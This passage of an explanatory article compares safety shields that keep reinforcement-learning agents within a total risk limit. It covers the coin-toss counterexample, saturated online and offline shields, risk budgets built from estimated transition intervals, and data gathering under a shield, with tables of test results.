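Memory alone doesn't solve the problem. In another example, a coin toss sends the agent to a left or a right room. Each room has a safe door and a bad door, behind which a ghost is certain to catch the agent. The designer accepts a total risk of 50%. A policy that takes the bad door in only one room, left or right, meets this limit, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to fail.

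Suppose the toss sends the agent left, and it tries to take the bad door. The shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the right room. Blocking the door may interfere with an acceptable policy, but if the shield allows it, it must block the bad door on the right, which interferes with the other acceptable policy. Heck and colleagues conclude that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, some small MDP has no shield that always enforces the limit and never interferes with an acceptable policy. When the limit is zero, the absolute shield meets both requirements.

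Two compromises are the *optimistic* shield, which assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible wherever the shield cannot observe it, and the *pessimistic* shield, which assumes the opposite. The table gives the total risk of an agent that always prefers the more dangerous option.

| Shield | Three rooms, limit 20% | Coin toss, limit 50% |
|---|---|---|
| none | 27.1% | 100% |
| safest actions only | 10% | 0% |
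| δ-shield, δ = 0.5 | 27.1% | 0% |
| optimistic | 19% | 100% |
| pessimistic | 19% | 0% |

In the three rooms, the optimistic shield allows the first shortcut and blocks the second. The pessimistic shield requires a detour first and then allows a shortcut. After the coin toss, the optimistic shield allows the bad door whichever way the coin lands, which breaks the limit, while the pessimistic shield never allows it. In the experiments of Heck and colleagues, the pessimistic shield permitted the same actions as the absolute shield.

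### Shields that learn what they can afford to allow

The best shield for the coin toss must allow the bad door on one side, either left or right, and block it on the other. Heck and colleagues call a shield *saturated* if it keeps the risk limit and allowing any further policy would break that limit. Such shields always exist, but there are usually many, and the right choice depends on the agent's goal.

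The shield is therefore built from the agent's own behavior. It starts by allowing only the safest actions. The *offline* version goes through a log of choices the agent tried to make, adds each one to the list of allowed choices, and recalculates the highest total risk any agent could incur under the enlarged list. If that risk exceeds the limit, it removes the choice. The *online* version starts without a log and does the same after every episode.

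The online shield must update only after an episode ends. If it updated during the episode, it could allow the bad door on the left after one toss, because that door alone keeps the risk within the stated limit, and allow the bad door on the right after the other toss for the same reason. The agent would then be certain to fail, although each update looked safe on its own.

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on four small models with three kinds of agent. In one test, an agent that ignored safety had to deliver packages by drone on a 13 × 8 grid. Without a shield, its total risk was 24%, above the 20% limit.

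| Shield | Total risk | Share of choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| safest actions only | 0% | 21% |
| δ-shield with a fixed allowance instead of a ratio | 24% | 100% |
| online | 16% | 54% |
| offline | 20% | 66% |
| offline without memory | 5% | 24% |

The δ-shield allowed every action and failed to keep to the limit, while the absolute shield blocked four-fifths of the actions the agent tried to take. The new shields kept to the limit and allowed two to three times as many choices as the absolute shield. The last row shows how much of this freedom depends on keeping a record of the agent's earlier actions.

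The gains were smaller elsewhere. For an agent that moved at random on the same grid, the online shield allowed 72% of choices, no more than the absolute shield. A list of approved histories probably helps a random agent little because it rarely repeats a history. In most of the tests, the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness within 40,000 construction steps.

The guarantee covers every agent, including one that changes its policy between episodes, so it also holds during learning. But it requires exact knowledge of all the transition probabilities, and Heck and colleagues tested it with fixed agents rather than agents in training.

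### Risk budgets for estimated probabilities

In June 2026, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues published a method that drops the requirement for exact probabilities. It also avoids the coin-toss problem by making the agent commit in advance.

The shield gives the agent a *violation budget*, the probability of a violation that it is still allowed. With each action, the agent assigns a budget to every possible next state. Each budget must be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state, and the expected value of the new budgets must not exceed the current one. Before the coin toss, the agent might assign a budget of 100% to the left room and 0% to the right. The average is 50%, which meets the limit. If the toss sends the agent right, it has no budget for the bad door. Because the agent declares both budgets before the toss, the shield can allow every acceptable policy while keeping the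 total risk within the limit.

Suppose the agent has a risk budget of 1% and takes an action that leads to a junction with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a corridor. The lowest achievable risk is 5% at the junction and zero in the corridor. Assigning 5% to the junction uses 0.1 × 5% = 0.5%, or half the budget. The agent can assign the other half to the corridor, which gets 0.5% / 0.9, or about 0.56%.

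If the designer knows only that the probability of reaching the junction is between 0.05 and 0.15, the shield uses 0.15, the worse value. The junction then uses 0.75%, and the corridor gets only 0.25% / 0.85, or about 0.29%. Narrower intervals give the agent more freedom to act.

The intervals come from trials in a simulator before training begins. Their width depends on the number of trials and on a confidence level, which was 95% in the experiments. If all the true probabilities lie within their intervals, every policy the shield permits meets the safety limit on the real MDP, both during and after learning. There is up to a 5% chance that some true probability lies outside its interval. With a limit of 1%, the overall chance of a violation could be as high as 5% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 6%.

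Since trials alone cannot rule out a move, the method also needs either the graph of possible transitions or a lower bound on the probability of any transition that can occur. Suppose every possible move has a probability of at least 5%, and a ghost has turned left in all of 72 trials. The lower end of a 95% confidence interval for "left" then exceeds 0.95, so any other move would have a probability below 5% and can be ruled out at that confidence level. In practice the method needs more trials, because all the intervals together have to reach the stated confidence.

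Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shields on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and a Pac-Man game, using 10 to 20,000 trials per state and action. The new shields met the required safety probability throughout. Shields that treated the observed frequencies as exact often fell short of it with small or moderate samples, though they frequently earned good rewards. With too few trials, the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet the limit, as in the slippery version of Pac-Man. With more trials, the rewards approached those of an agent whose shield had the true probabilities.

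The measurements are only a rough check on the theory, because each evaluation used 15 episodes. A single violation lowered the measured safety by almost seven percentage points, and a result of 100% is not enough to tell a risk of 1% from one of 3%.

### Gathering the data under a shield

The initial trials are harmless in a simulator that the designer can set to any state, but a robot that has to gather its data in the real world would carry them out unprotected. Brorholt and colleagues (August 2026) address the real-world case. They assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, and that every run begins in the normal starting state.

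The agent trains under a shield from the beginning, and the system counts the results of its actions. From time to time it re-estimates the probabilities and computes a new shield with the fixed limit θ and the fallback κ described above. The estimates can be single numbers or intervals. The single-number version adds a little weight to every possible transition, so that a rare one doesn't get a probability of zero just because it hasn't happened yet. For example, if an action has two possible results and eight trials have all produced the same one, a weight of 2 gives the other result a probability of 1/10.

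Early on, the intervals are so wide that a cautious shield may find no action with an acceptable risk. It then allows the actions closest to the safest one, so the agent can always move, but these actions can exceed the stated limit. The shield also does not account for the risks the agent has already taken, as in the three-room example. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge both points. Their limit therefore applies to the next few steps under the current estimate, not to the whole run.

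A designer without even a graph of the environment can still attach costs to violations, as PPO-LTL, another recent method, does for LTL rules. A ceiling on these costs limits their average, as in the constrained MDPs described at the start. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write that Lagrangian methods, a common way to train an agent with such costs, are often effective but cannot provably guarantee safety at any given time.

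| Method | What the designer must supply | What is guaranteed | During learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | a model of the ghosts | each action's ten-step risk is at most 1/δ times the lowest available | yes, if the model is right, but with no limit on the total |
| Hasanbeig and colleagues | an initial belief and nearby labels | convergence in the long run | no proven limit |
| Heck and colleagues | all transition probabilities | a limit on the total risk of a run | yes, from the first run |
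| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | simulator trials, plus the graph or a smallest probability | a limit on the total risk of a run, with stated confidence | yes, once the trials are complete |
| Brorholt and colleagues | the graph | a limit on short-term risk under the current estimate, where some action meets it | only as far as the estimate is right |

Even a limit on the total risk in a game covers only that game. Risk adds up over 300 training games just as it does over 300 decisions, so a designer who wants to keep the risk over the entire training period to 1% has to limit the risk in each game to about 0.0034%.
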